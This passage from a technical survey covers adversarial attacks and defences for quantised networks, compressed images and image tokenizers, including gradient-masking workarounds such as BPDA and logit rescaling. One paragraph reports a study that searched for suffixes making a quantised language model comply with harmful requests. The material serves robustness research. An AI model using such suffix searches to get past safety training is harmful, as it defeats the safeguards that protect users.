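Ravikumar and colleagues varied the bit width of the inputs, weights and activations separately. They trained a network at each setting and attacked it with PGD at ε = 8/255, using BPDA wherever a quantiser blocked the gradient. To score transfer between two networks, they took the images that both classify correctly and measured the share of successful adversarial examples from one network that also fool the other.

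Only input quantisation had a consistent effect on transfer. Networks with 1- or 2-bit inputs were hard to fool with examples from other networks, but examples made on a 2-bit-input network transferred easily to the others. If pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only about 19% lie close enough to a threshold for the attacker to change their 2-bit code, so most of a transferred perturbation disappears at the input. Examples transferred from a 2-bit-input network to the others keep their whole perturbation. The effects of weight and activation precision varied so much between datasets and network designs that Ravikumar and colleagues make no general recommendation.

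The transfer score may exaggerate this asymmetry. Suppose an attack on the full-precision network succeeds on all 100 test images, and 50 of the resulting examples also fool the 2-bit-input network. An attack on the 2-bit-input network succeeds on only the 50 easiest images, and 45 of those examples also fool the full-precision network. The scores are 50% and 90%, although fewer examples transferred from the second attack.

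Coarse inputs also reduce accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it was 93.3% at full precision, 88.2% with 2-bit inputs and 78.3% with 1-bit inputs. Ravikumar and colleagues report that 1-bit inputs raised accuracy under transfer attack by about 9%, less than the 15 points lost on clean images.

In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) rounded weights and activations instead of inputs. They attacked the ImageNet classifiers ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with a momentum version of PGD at ε = 16/255. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

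| Surrogate network | Same design, 32-bit | Same design, 2-bit | Other design, 32-bit | Other design, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 100.0% | 85.4% | 83.3% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 91.8% | 100.0% | 80.8% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 100.0% | 76.7% | 89.7% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 87.3% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 95.3% |

When both networks have the same design, a difference in bit width lowers the success rate, but the lowest rate is still 76.7%. For both designs, attacks transfer better from 2 bits to 32 than from 32 to 2. The transfer score's bias towards easy images can't explain this difference here, because attacks on the 2-bit networks succeeded on every image.

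When the attacker doesn't know the target's design, a 2-bit surrogate is usually the better choice. In the table, the 2-bit surrogate did slightly worse only in the attack from ResNet-18 on a 32-bit ResNet-34.

### A surrogate that mixes bit widths

Yang and colleagues used these results to build a surrogate whose examples work at several precisions:

1. Start from a trained network with 2-bit weights and activations.
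2. Fine-tune it for one pass through the training data, switching between 2-bit and full-precision activations from one batch to the next. Keep the weights at 2 bits.
3. Run the attack on this network, switching the activations in the same way at each step.

An example that relies on one set of thresholds is likely to lose its effect at the next step, when the activations change precision. The weights stay at 2 bits because of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using a stored mean and variance. These statistics differ greatly between 2-bit and 32-bit weights, so the same values would not suit both. Changing the precision of the activations doesn't cause this problem because the network rounds them after normalisation.

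With a ResNet-56 surrogate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the method raised PGD's average success rate against eleven low-bit networks from 42.5% to 81.4%. On ImageNet, it raised the momentum attack's average from 58.2% to 79.1% against seven ordinary full-precision networks, and from 23.3% to 34.6% against five adversarially trained ones. A stronger attack that also averages over transformed copies of the image had less room to improve and rose from 88.9% to 93.5% on the ordinary networks.

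Yang and colleagues credit the gains to reduced quantisation shift and better-aligned gradients. But the average cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the targets' rose only from 0.118 to 0.125, which seems too little to explain a gain of 21 points. The attack also improved greatly against full-precision targets, so matching bit widths can't be the whole explanation. Switching precision may stop the attack from exploiting details peculiar to one network, as transforming the image does.

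### Vanishing gradients and the temperature of the logits

Gupta and Ajanthan studied the extreme case of binary networks, in which every weight is −1 or 1. Some of their networks also had binary activations. PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 left these accuracies, before and after they rescaled the logits:

| Network | Attack | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
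| ResNet-18 | PGD | 0.00% | 26.98% | 8.57% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD, rescaled logits | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | PGD | 0.04% | 47.32% | 78.01% |
| VGG-16 | PGD, rescaled logits | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% |

Even with twenty random restarts, PGD left VGG-16 with 38.49% accuracy when only its weights were binary and 59.26% when its activations were binary too. But adversarial examples crafted on the full-precision network were more effective against the binary network than PGD run directly on it, which is a common sign of gradient masking.

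In the networks with binary weights, the gradient vanishes because the logits are too far apart. The probability of the correct class can then come so close to 1 that the loss gradient rounds to zero. In the binary-weight ResNet-18, a small change to the input changed the logits by about 35 times as much on average, compared with 8 times in the full-precision network. The binary-weight networks have no step functions between the pixels and the logits that would make the gradient zero by design.

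The attacker can again rescale the logits without changing any prediction, here by multiplying every logit by a positive number β before computing the loss. (This β has nothing to do with the smoothness constant in the transfer bounds.) The gradient of the loss with respect to the original logits becomes

β(p − y)

where p contains the class probabilities after rescaling, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If β is very large, p equals y on a correctly classified image and the gradient vanishes. If β is 0, the gradient vanishes as well.

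For example, if there are ten classes and the correct logit is 50 higher than each of the others, β = 0.136 gives the wrong classes a combined probability of 1%, which is enough for a usable gradient.

The temperature here is 1/β, and it acts on the network's output. It differs from the temperature T in earlier sections, which sets how gradual the steps are in a quantiser's surrogate. If the surrogate is used in the forward pass, changing T changes the values that reach the network and can change the predicted label, whereas the network's logits do not depend on β. An attack on binary activations may need both a surrogate for the steps and rescaled logits.

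Gupta and Ajanthan tried two ways of choosing β. One sets it to the inverse of the average magnification from input to logits, then lowers it if the wrong classes' total probability would be below 1%. The other searches for the β at which the gradient is most sensitive to small changes in the image. With either method, attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks succeeded almost every time.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so rescaling can affect the attack only by turning zeros into usable signs or changing some of the signs. The length of the sign vector is the square root of its number of non-zero entries, so it is at most 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image. On the binary-weight ResNet-18, the length averaged 43.9 before rescaling and 55.4 afterwards. If each image's gradient was either entirely zero or entirely non-zero before rescaling, it was zero for about 21% of images. PGD without rescaling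 failed on 29% of the images that the network classified correctly, so vanished gradients could explain most of the failures.

A β that is too low can weaken the attack. On an adversarially trained full-precision network, a fixed β of 0.1 raised accuracy under PGD from 48.73% to 61.27%. This low value probably spreads the gradient over all the wrong classes, when the attacker needs to reach only the easiest one.

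Low precision does not always make gradients vanish. Binary networks for ImageNet usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors between layers. Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in such networks, and ordinary PGD succeeded against them on every image.

### Recent measurements

*AERIAL* (2026) tested transfer in both directions on networks that classify recordings of brain activity. A direct attack reduced an 8-bit network's accuracy to 22.57%, and examples transferred from the full-precision network reduced it to 22.78%. The full-precision network's accuracy fell to 22.83% under a direct attack and to 22.92% with examples transferred from the 8-bit network. For a version trained with rounding, the cosine between the 8-bit and full-precision gradients was 0.998. Neither masking nor misalignment was noticeable, which suggests that Costa and Pinto's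 cosines of zero are not typical of 8-bit networks.

*AERIAL* simulated the 8-bit arithmetic in software for the attack and then compared the simulation with a network running on a small Nvidia computer. The two gave the same label for 97.84% of the attacked inputs, although the hardware did some arithmetic at full precision. Costa and Pinto left out gradient attacks on their integer networks because their format allows no exact gradient. A similar simulation might have provided an approximate gradient.

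There is less evidence on language models. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) gives an example in which a capital letter in "python" and an extra "the" made a code-writing model fail, while its quantised versions still produced correct code. The paper suggests that rounding acts like noise and makes a model rely on more robust features. But the example shows that the original and quantised models fail on different inputs, and is little evidence of which fails more often.

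*Jagged Robustness* (2026) found the opposite case in Qwen3-4B, an open language model. It searched for suffixes (text added to the end of a harmful request) and found some that made only the quantised model more likely to comply. However, the compliant answers tended to be superficial, and the paper did not look for suffixes that work only on the full-precision model. Its separate benchmarks also showed weaker safeguards after quantisation, but they used only 300 samples and another language model as judge. Even so, one suffix that works only after quantisation is enough to show that safety tests on the full-precision model can miss failures in the version people use.

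### When low precision is a defence

Rounding only the weights cannot remove a perturbation, because the perturbed image reaches the first layer unchanged. It could still make a network more robust by chance, but Gupta and Ajanthan's results show no sign of this. Their networks were robust because of adversarial training, and binary weights reduced that robustness. Under the rescaled attacks, the adversarially trained networks with binary weights kept between 39% and 42% accuracy, compared with 47% for the full-precision network.

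Rounding activations can remove a perturbation, but the perturbation can usually grow before the first rounding step. A typical first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of 27 pixel values, from a 3 × 3 patch in three colours. If the attacker moves all 27 in the harmful direction, their effects add up. The combined change may span several codes with 8-bit activations. It often won't flip a binary activation, yet the rescaled attack still reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks with binary activations to almost zero.

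The case for a real defence is strongest when the inputs are coarsely quantised, because each pixel is rounded before its change can combine with others. At ε = 0.01, an attacker can change the code of only about 2% of one-bit inputs if their original values are evenly spread. Under direct attack at the same ε, Ravikumar and colleagues' networks with 1- and 2-bit inputs were more than six times as accurate as the full-precision network. These accuracies were measured with BPDA, so they are upper bounds. Jia and Rinard's exact results are firmer evidence, but their networks combined coarse inputs with binary layers and robust training, so the results do not show how much the low precision inside the network contributed.

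## Lossy compression and learned codebooks

A defence can also transform the image before quantising it. JPEG rounds frequency coefficients, while learned codecs and image tokenizers quantise features that a neural network computes from the pixels. The attacker's budget still limits how much each pixel can change, but the transformation determines how far those changes can move the values being quantised.

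### JPEG

JPEG splits an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and applies a cosine transform to each one. The transform replaces the 64 pixel values with 64 coefficients, one for each pattern in a set ranging from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. JPEG then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by the step size and reverses the transform. Fine patterns have larger steps because, as *Feature Distillation* (2018) notes, the eye is less sensitive to them. A quality setting scales all the steps together.

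At quality 75, JPEG's standard brightness table has a step of 8 for the uniform pattern and 50 for the finest one. With a budget of 2/255, an attacker who moves all 64 pixels the same way can change the uniform pattern's coefficient by 16, or two full steps. The finest pattern's coefficient can change by at most 13. In most photographs it starts near zero, so it stays below 25 and rounds back to zero. JPEG is therefore much better at removing fine noise than broad patterns. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), an early proposal to use JPEG as a defence, found that it easily removed DeepFool's very small changes, but the attack was not designed to account for compression.

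Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, did take it into account, by adding a differentiable version of JPEG to the model under attack. They replaced rounding with a cubic function. If u is the coefficient divided by its step size, then

s(u) = round(u) + (u − round(u))³

The slope is 0.75 at a threshold and falls to 0 at a whole number. Each pixel's gradient is a sum over 64 coefficients, so these slopes can affect its sign, as they do with thermometer codes.

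Some other JPEG surrogates replace rounding with added uniform noise one quantisation step wide, as *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes. Others approximate rounding with a Fourier series. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) used a Fourier version to train a network that processes camera images, and truncated the series to save computation. Truncation is risky for an attacker. With one term, the usual series is u − sin(2πu)/π, where u is the coefficient divided by its quantisation step, and its slope is negative whenever u is within 1/6 of a whole number. BPDA would then reverse the gradient for a third of evenly spread coefficients, including the many fine-detail coefficients near zero.

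When the backward pass replaces rounding with the identity, the inverse transform cancels the transform and the multiplication cancels the division, so the gradient is the same as if the whole codec were the identity, apart from clipping and JPEG's reduced colour resolution. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which alters photographs to stop people from training deepfake generators on them, says this surrogate lets the optimiser detect which frequencies survive compression. The optimiser can do so only through the forward pass, because the gradient does not down-weight the frequencies that rounding erases.

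The attacker also needs to know the quality setting. Suppose an attacker raises the coefficient for uniform brightness from 21 to 25. At quality 50 the quantisation step is 16, so the decoded value changes from 16 to 32. At quality 75 the step is 8, and both 21 and 25 decode to 24. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) says that examples made by this kind of attack for quality 50 fail at quality 75. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) uses data to choose a setting that imitates a particular platform.

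Shin and Song attacked several compression levels at once and reported success rates up to 691 times the baseline's. Since a success rate cannot exceed 100%, the baseline in that case succeeded on less than 0.15% of images. The ratio mostly shows how badly an attack can perform if it ignores compression.

### Learned codecs and realistic decoders

A learned codec replaces the cosine transform with an encoder network, rounds the encoder's output features and uses a decoder network to rebuild the image. Its designers can train the decoder to stay close to the original pixels or to produce an image that looks real. A decoder trained for realism generates plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has removed the original.

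Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, placed several codecs in front of ImageNet classifiers and attacked them with PGD in different ways. One attack ignored the codec, and another took gradients through it. Two used BPDA, with either the identity or a U-Net, an image-to-image network that they had trained to imitate the codec. These are the accuracies for a ResNet-50 classifier at ε = 4/255:

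| Codec | No attack | Codec ignored | PGD through codec | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

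Hyperprior seems immune to PGD but has almost no robustness. When Räber and colleagues replaced its gradient with random numbers, the attack worked about as well, so the original gradient contained no useful information. The U-Net provided a gradient that the attack could use.

They also tried two attacks designed for codecs. The first pushed the decoded image as far as possible from the input without using the classifier, and was weak at this budget. The second attacked a realistic decoder using gradients from the same codec at a different realism setting. At ε = 8/255, gradients from a much less realistic setting lowered the accuracy of high-realism CRDR from 24.32% to 21.18%, so a less faithful surrogate was again slightly more useful.

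Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes a codec harder to attack. They suggest that invented detail covers the adversarial noise, and that realistic images avoid compression artefacts, which classifiers handle badly. Comparing HiFiC with Hyperprior gives weak evidence for this because HiFiC seems to discard much more of the image. It reduces accuracy more when there is no attack, and it removes more of the noise when the attacker ignores the codec. The two versions of CRDR make a better comparison because they differ only in their realism setting.

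Most of the attacks ran for only ten steps, which flattered CRDR. Räber and colleagues reran PGD with more steps on 5,000 images:

| Steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 13.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.54% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.30% |

High realism also improves accuracy without an attack, from 46.14% to 62.02% on these images, but that explains little of the gap under attack. After 400 steps at 4/255, the low-realism version still correctly classified 17% of the images it had got right before the attack, compared with 31% for the high-realism version. If the high-realism version had also kept only 17%, its accuracy would have been about 10% instead of 19%.

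Gradient masking may make both versions of CRDR look more robust than they are, because the loss around an attacked image varied about six times as much with either version as with the classifier alone. The loss was no rougher at high realism, so masking probably doesn't explain the high-realism version's advantage. Räber and colleagues left out codecs based on diffusion models, which are the most realistic, because attacking them takes too much computation.

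Their test of repeated JPEG compression shows masking much more clearly. A defence that compressed each image 50 times kept 67.92% accuracy at 8/255 when PGD went through a differentiable version of all 50 rounds. When the surrogate contained only one round, the same defence's accuracy fell to 7.10%. The cubic function's slope probably explains this. After the first round, the coefficients lie close to whole numbers, where the slope is almost zero, so each further round multiplies the gradient by nearly zero. The later rounds change the image very little, so the attacker can safely leave them out of the surrogate.

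CRDR also failed to help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues added it to eleven of the best adversarially trained ImageNet models, and accuracy fell on all eleven, both with and without an attack. Coarse rounding had the same effect on Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

### Image tokenizers

An image tokenizer replaces each of an encoder's feature vectors with its nearest code and outputs a list of code numbers, called tokens. A decoder can turn the codes back into an image, a classifier can label the image directly from them, or a language model can take them as input and answer questions about the image.

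TiTok, the tokenizer in FuseLIP, compresses a 256 × 256 colour image into 128 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 codes. The tokens take 208 bytes, compared with 196,608 for the raw pixels. Adversarial noise can still change the tokens, because the encoder comes before the quantiser and can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features. The number of codes an attacker can reach therefore depends on the encoder as well as on ε.

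Bhagwatkar and colleagues exploited this with the attack described earlier, which moves the feature vectors as far as possible and needs no labels. On three classifiers, it usually did nearly as well as an attack through the whole model, though it lagged at small budgets. Without an attack, the classifier using UniTok, a tokenizer with eight codebooks, classified 99.2% of Imagenette photographs correctly. At a budget of 2/255, the feature attack reduced this to 7.1%, and AutoAttack with a straight-through estimator at the quantiser reduced it to 0.0%.

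The feature attack did much worse on FuseLIP. At 2/255, the larger version kept 70.5% accuracy on Imagenette under the feature attack, compared with 2.6% under the attack through the whole model. The feature attack was also weaker against a language model that uses UniTok to answer questions about photographs. Accuracy on one standard set of questions was 73.2% without an attack, 43.9% under the feature attack and 14.4% under attacks through the whole model. Moving the features as far as possible works well only if the next network is sensitive to the direction in which they move.

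An attacker can choose that direction by picking a target image and moving the input's features towards the target's. With a perturbation of 4/255, this made the language model describe a still life of fruit as a Samoyed dog, although the attack never used the language model. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues decoded the tokens from such an attack, the resulting image resembled the target. A targeted attack through a classifier also changed the label, but its tokens still decoded to an image resembling the original photograph.

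### Fine-tuning the encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then used the feature attack to train a defence. For each training image, they searched for a change that moved the features a long way, and adjusted the encoder so that the altered image produced nearly the same features as the original image had before fine-tuning. The codebook and the networks after it stayed the same. This table gives UniTok's accuracy before and after fine-tuning at a budget of 8/255:

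| Encoder | Attack | Imagenette, 2/255 | Imagenette, 4/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Features only | 7.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Original | AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned | Features only | 97.4% | 97.4% | 61.7% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned | AutoAttack | 91.5% | 82.7% | 40.3% | 23.6% |

Without an attack, fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 97.8% on Imagenette and from 67.3% to 58.3% on ImageNet. The 61.7% accuracy under attack is higher than 58.3%, perhaps because the two tests used different images. Fine-tuning therefore restored much of the lost accuracy on Imagenette, which has ten easy classes, but less on ImageNet, which has a thousand.

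The feature attack is a poor test of an encoder trained to resist it. On ImageNet at 4/255, it missed adversarial examples for at least 38% of images. The token counts are misleading for the same reason. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that, for FuseLIP with an encoder fine-tuned in the same way, the feature attack changed an average of 0.0 of the 128 tokens. But at the same 4/255 budget, AutoAttack reduced the larger version's Imagenette accuracy from 89.6% to 48.8%, which is impossible without changing tokens.

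### Token flips and displacement

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that attacks could change nearly every token and still fail. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of changing a token from the effect of moving its feature vector. They attacked four tokenizers using chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and skin. One, MedITok, has the same design as UniTok but was trained on medical images.

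They compared two attacks that use no labels. Both push each feature vector towards the nearest boundary with another code. The first attack's objective stops increasing once the vector has crossed the boundary and the token has flipped, while the second's keeps increasing as the vector moves further. Comparing them shows whether flipping tokens is enough to do harm.

Loughzali and colleagues measured the damage by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On what they call the token path, a simple linear classifier makes the diagnosis from the codes. Their budget of 2/255 applies to pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, so it allows a change of only one grey level. The table gives averages over the three kinds of image:

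| Tokenizer | AUC, no attack | Stops at boundary: flips | Displacement | AUC | Keeps pushing: flips | Displacement | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok | 0.919 | 99.3% | 21.6 | 0.868 | 98.6% | 50.2 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.907 | 99.0% | 11.3 | 0.886 | 99.0% | 22.8 | 0.721 |
| VQ-16 | 0.863 | 96.7% | 35.9 | 0.864 | 98.0% | 75.3 | 0.836 |

Both attacks on MedITok flipped about 99% of the tokens, but only the one that kept pushing past the threshold ruined the diagnosis. To succeed, an attack must therefore both cross a threshold and produce a new code that differs from the old one in a way that the next network uses.

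For example, suppose a classifier uses only the first coordinate of each code, and the original code is (0, 0). Changing the token counts as one flip whatever the new code is. A flip to (0.1, 0.3) changes the score by only 0.1, while a flip to (2, 1) changes it by 2. A flip to (0, 3) moves the code farther than either but leaves the score unchanged.

An attack that stops at the boundary tends to produce neighbouring codes, whose small differences may partly cancel over many tokens. If the attack keeps moving the features past the boundary, the codes have to follow, as the earlier bound for large movements implies. MedITok's AUC fell to 0.239, which means that healthy images usually got higher disease scores than diseased ones. Scrambled codes would give an AUC near 0.5, so the attack did more than scramble them.

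Loughzali and colleagues conclude that displacement causes the harm, but their results for VQ-16 show that distance alone is not enough to cause much harm. The second attack moved the features twice as far as the first, yet AUC was only 0.027 lower than without an attack. This may be partly because the attack measured distances to VQ-16's boundaries without a normalisation step that the real quantiser applies.

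The next network's role is even clearer when a decoder rebuilds the image and an ordinary image classifier makes the diagnosis. On this route, MedITok's AUC fell only from 0.954 to 0.923 under the attack that kept pushing. An attack that used the labels and took gradients through the decoder and classifier reduced it to 0.000 while flipping only 81.3% of the tokens. The same images gave an AUC of 0.744 on the token path, so the same codes can do much more harm on one route than on the other.

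Loughzali and colleagues then attacked LLaVA-Med, a language model that answers questions about medical images and uses MedITok as its encoder. They began with 99 questions about image type or body part that the model had answered correctly. As before, the attacks used only the tokenizer.

| Budget | Keeps pushing: flips | Displacement | Correct | Stops at boundary: flips | Displacement | Correct |
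|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98.7% | 50.6 | 59% | 99.5% | 24.9 | 96% |
| 4/255 | 99.8% | 65.1 | 13% | 99.9% | 32.2 | 97% |
| 8/255 | 100.0% | 71.3 | 1% | 100.0% | 38.6 | 98% |

The share of flipped tokens hardly changed between budgets, so it cannot explain the fall from 59% to 1%. Random noise at 8/255 flipped 74.6% of the tokens and left 98% of the answers correct. On diagnostic questions, the attack that kept pushing made the model report eye disease in all seven healthy retinas it had previously judged correctly, and call all six malignant skin lesions benign. These diagnostic counts are very small, and LLaVA-Med is the only language model in the study.

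The tokenizer results also come from small samples, with at most 256 images per dataset, and Loughzali and colleagues give no confidence intervals. For one dataset with 128 diseased and 128 healthy images, an AUC near 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.02. MedITok's fall to 0.239 is far too large to be sampling error, but VQ-16's fall of 0.027 could be.

### Tokenizer defences under BPDA

Loughzali and colleagues tested six defences, including fine-tuning the encoder, the decoder or both. They first used attacks that did not account for the defence, and a classifier diagnosing the decoded images had AUCs between 0.858 and 0.996 with the fine-tuned versions. BPDA with a straight-through estimator reduced these AUCs to about 0.000 on every tokenizer with a learned codebook.

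They attribute the earlier figures to gradient masking, but the first tests may have been too easy. Those tests reused images made to attack the original tokenizer, whereas BPDA attacked the fine-tuned model and was designed to cause classification errors. The fine-tuned encoder resisted new attacks of the kind it had trained on, but failed against BPDA and a Carlini–Wagner attack, whose objectives differed from the one used in training.

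The fine-tuned encoders of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, by contrast, kept much of their accuracy under AutoAttack, probably because of how they were trained. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the whole ImageNet training set and made new adversarial examples as the encoder changed. Loughzali and colleagues used 128 images and adversarial examples prepared in advance, so their encoder was never trained on attacks adapted to its new weights.

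The decoder defence borrowed Räber and colleagues' idea that realistic images are harder to attack, and was also trained on 128 images. It raised the AUC for MedITok's decoded images from 0.697 to 0.869 at 8/255, but BPDA removed the gain. This is evidence against this decoder, but it doesn't show whether a well-trained realistic decoder would help.

Another defence adds noise to the features just before quantisation and takes a majority vote over repeated runs. This makes it possible to certify that an answer will not change if the features move by less than a certain distance, but a small change to the pixels can move them much farther. The attack that used labels reduced the defence's AUC to 0.000 on all four tokenizers. A high certification rate also does not imply high accuracy. On two datasets, at least 98% of images had certified answers with one tokenizer, but accuracy was exactly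 50%, no better than giving the same answer every time.

That tokenizer, which uses finite scalar quantisation (FSQ), was the partial exception in the BPDA tests. FSQ rounds each feature to fixed levels instead of choosing from a learned codebook. The fine-tuned versions had AUCs between 0.014, which is close to total failure, and 0.781, which suggests some resistance or a weaker attack, on the retina and skin images. Without fine-tuning, the attack that used labels reduced FSQ's AUC on decoded images to 0.000, as it did for MedITok.

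FSQ does not help separate flips from displacement either. The attack that kept pushing moved its features only slightly farther than the one that stopped (1.82 compared with 1.66), and AUC on the token path was nearly the same after both (0.769 and 0.764). FSQ also had the lowest AUC on decoded images without an attack (0.847 compared with about 0.95 for the others), so any resistance it has may come partly from discarding information needed for diagnosis.
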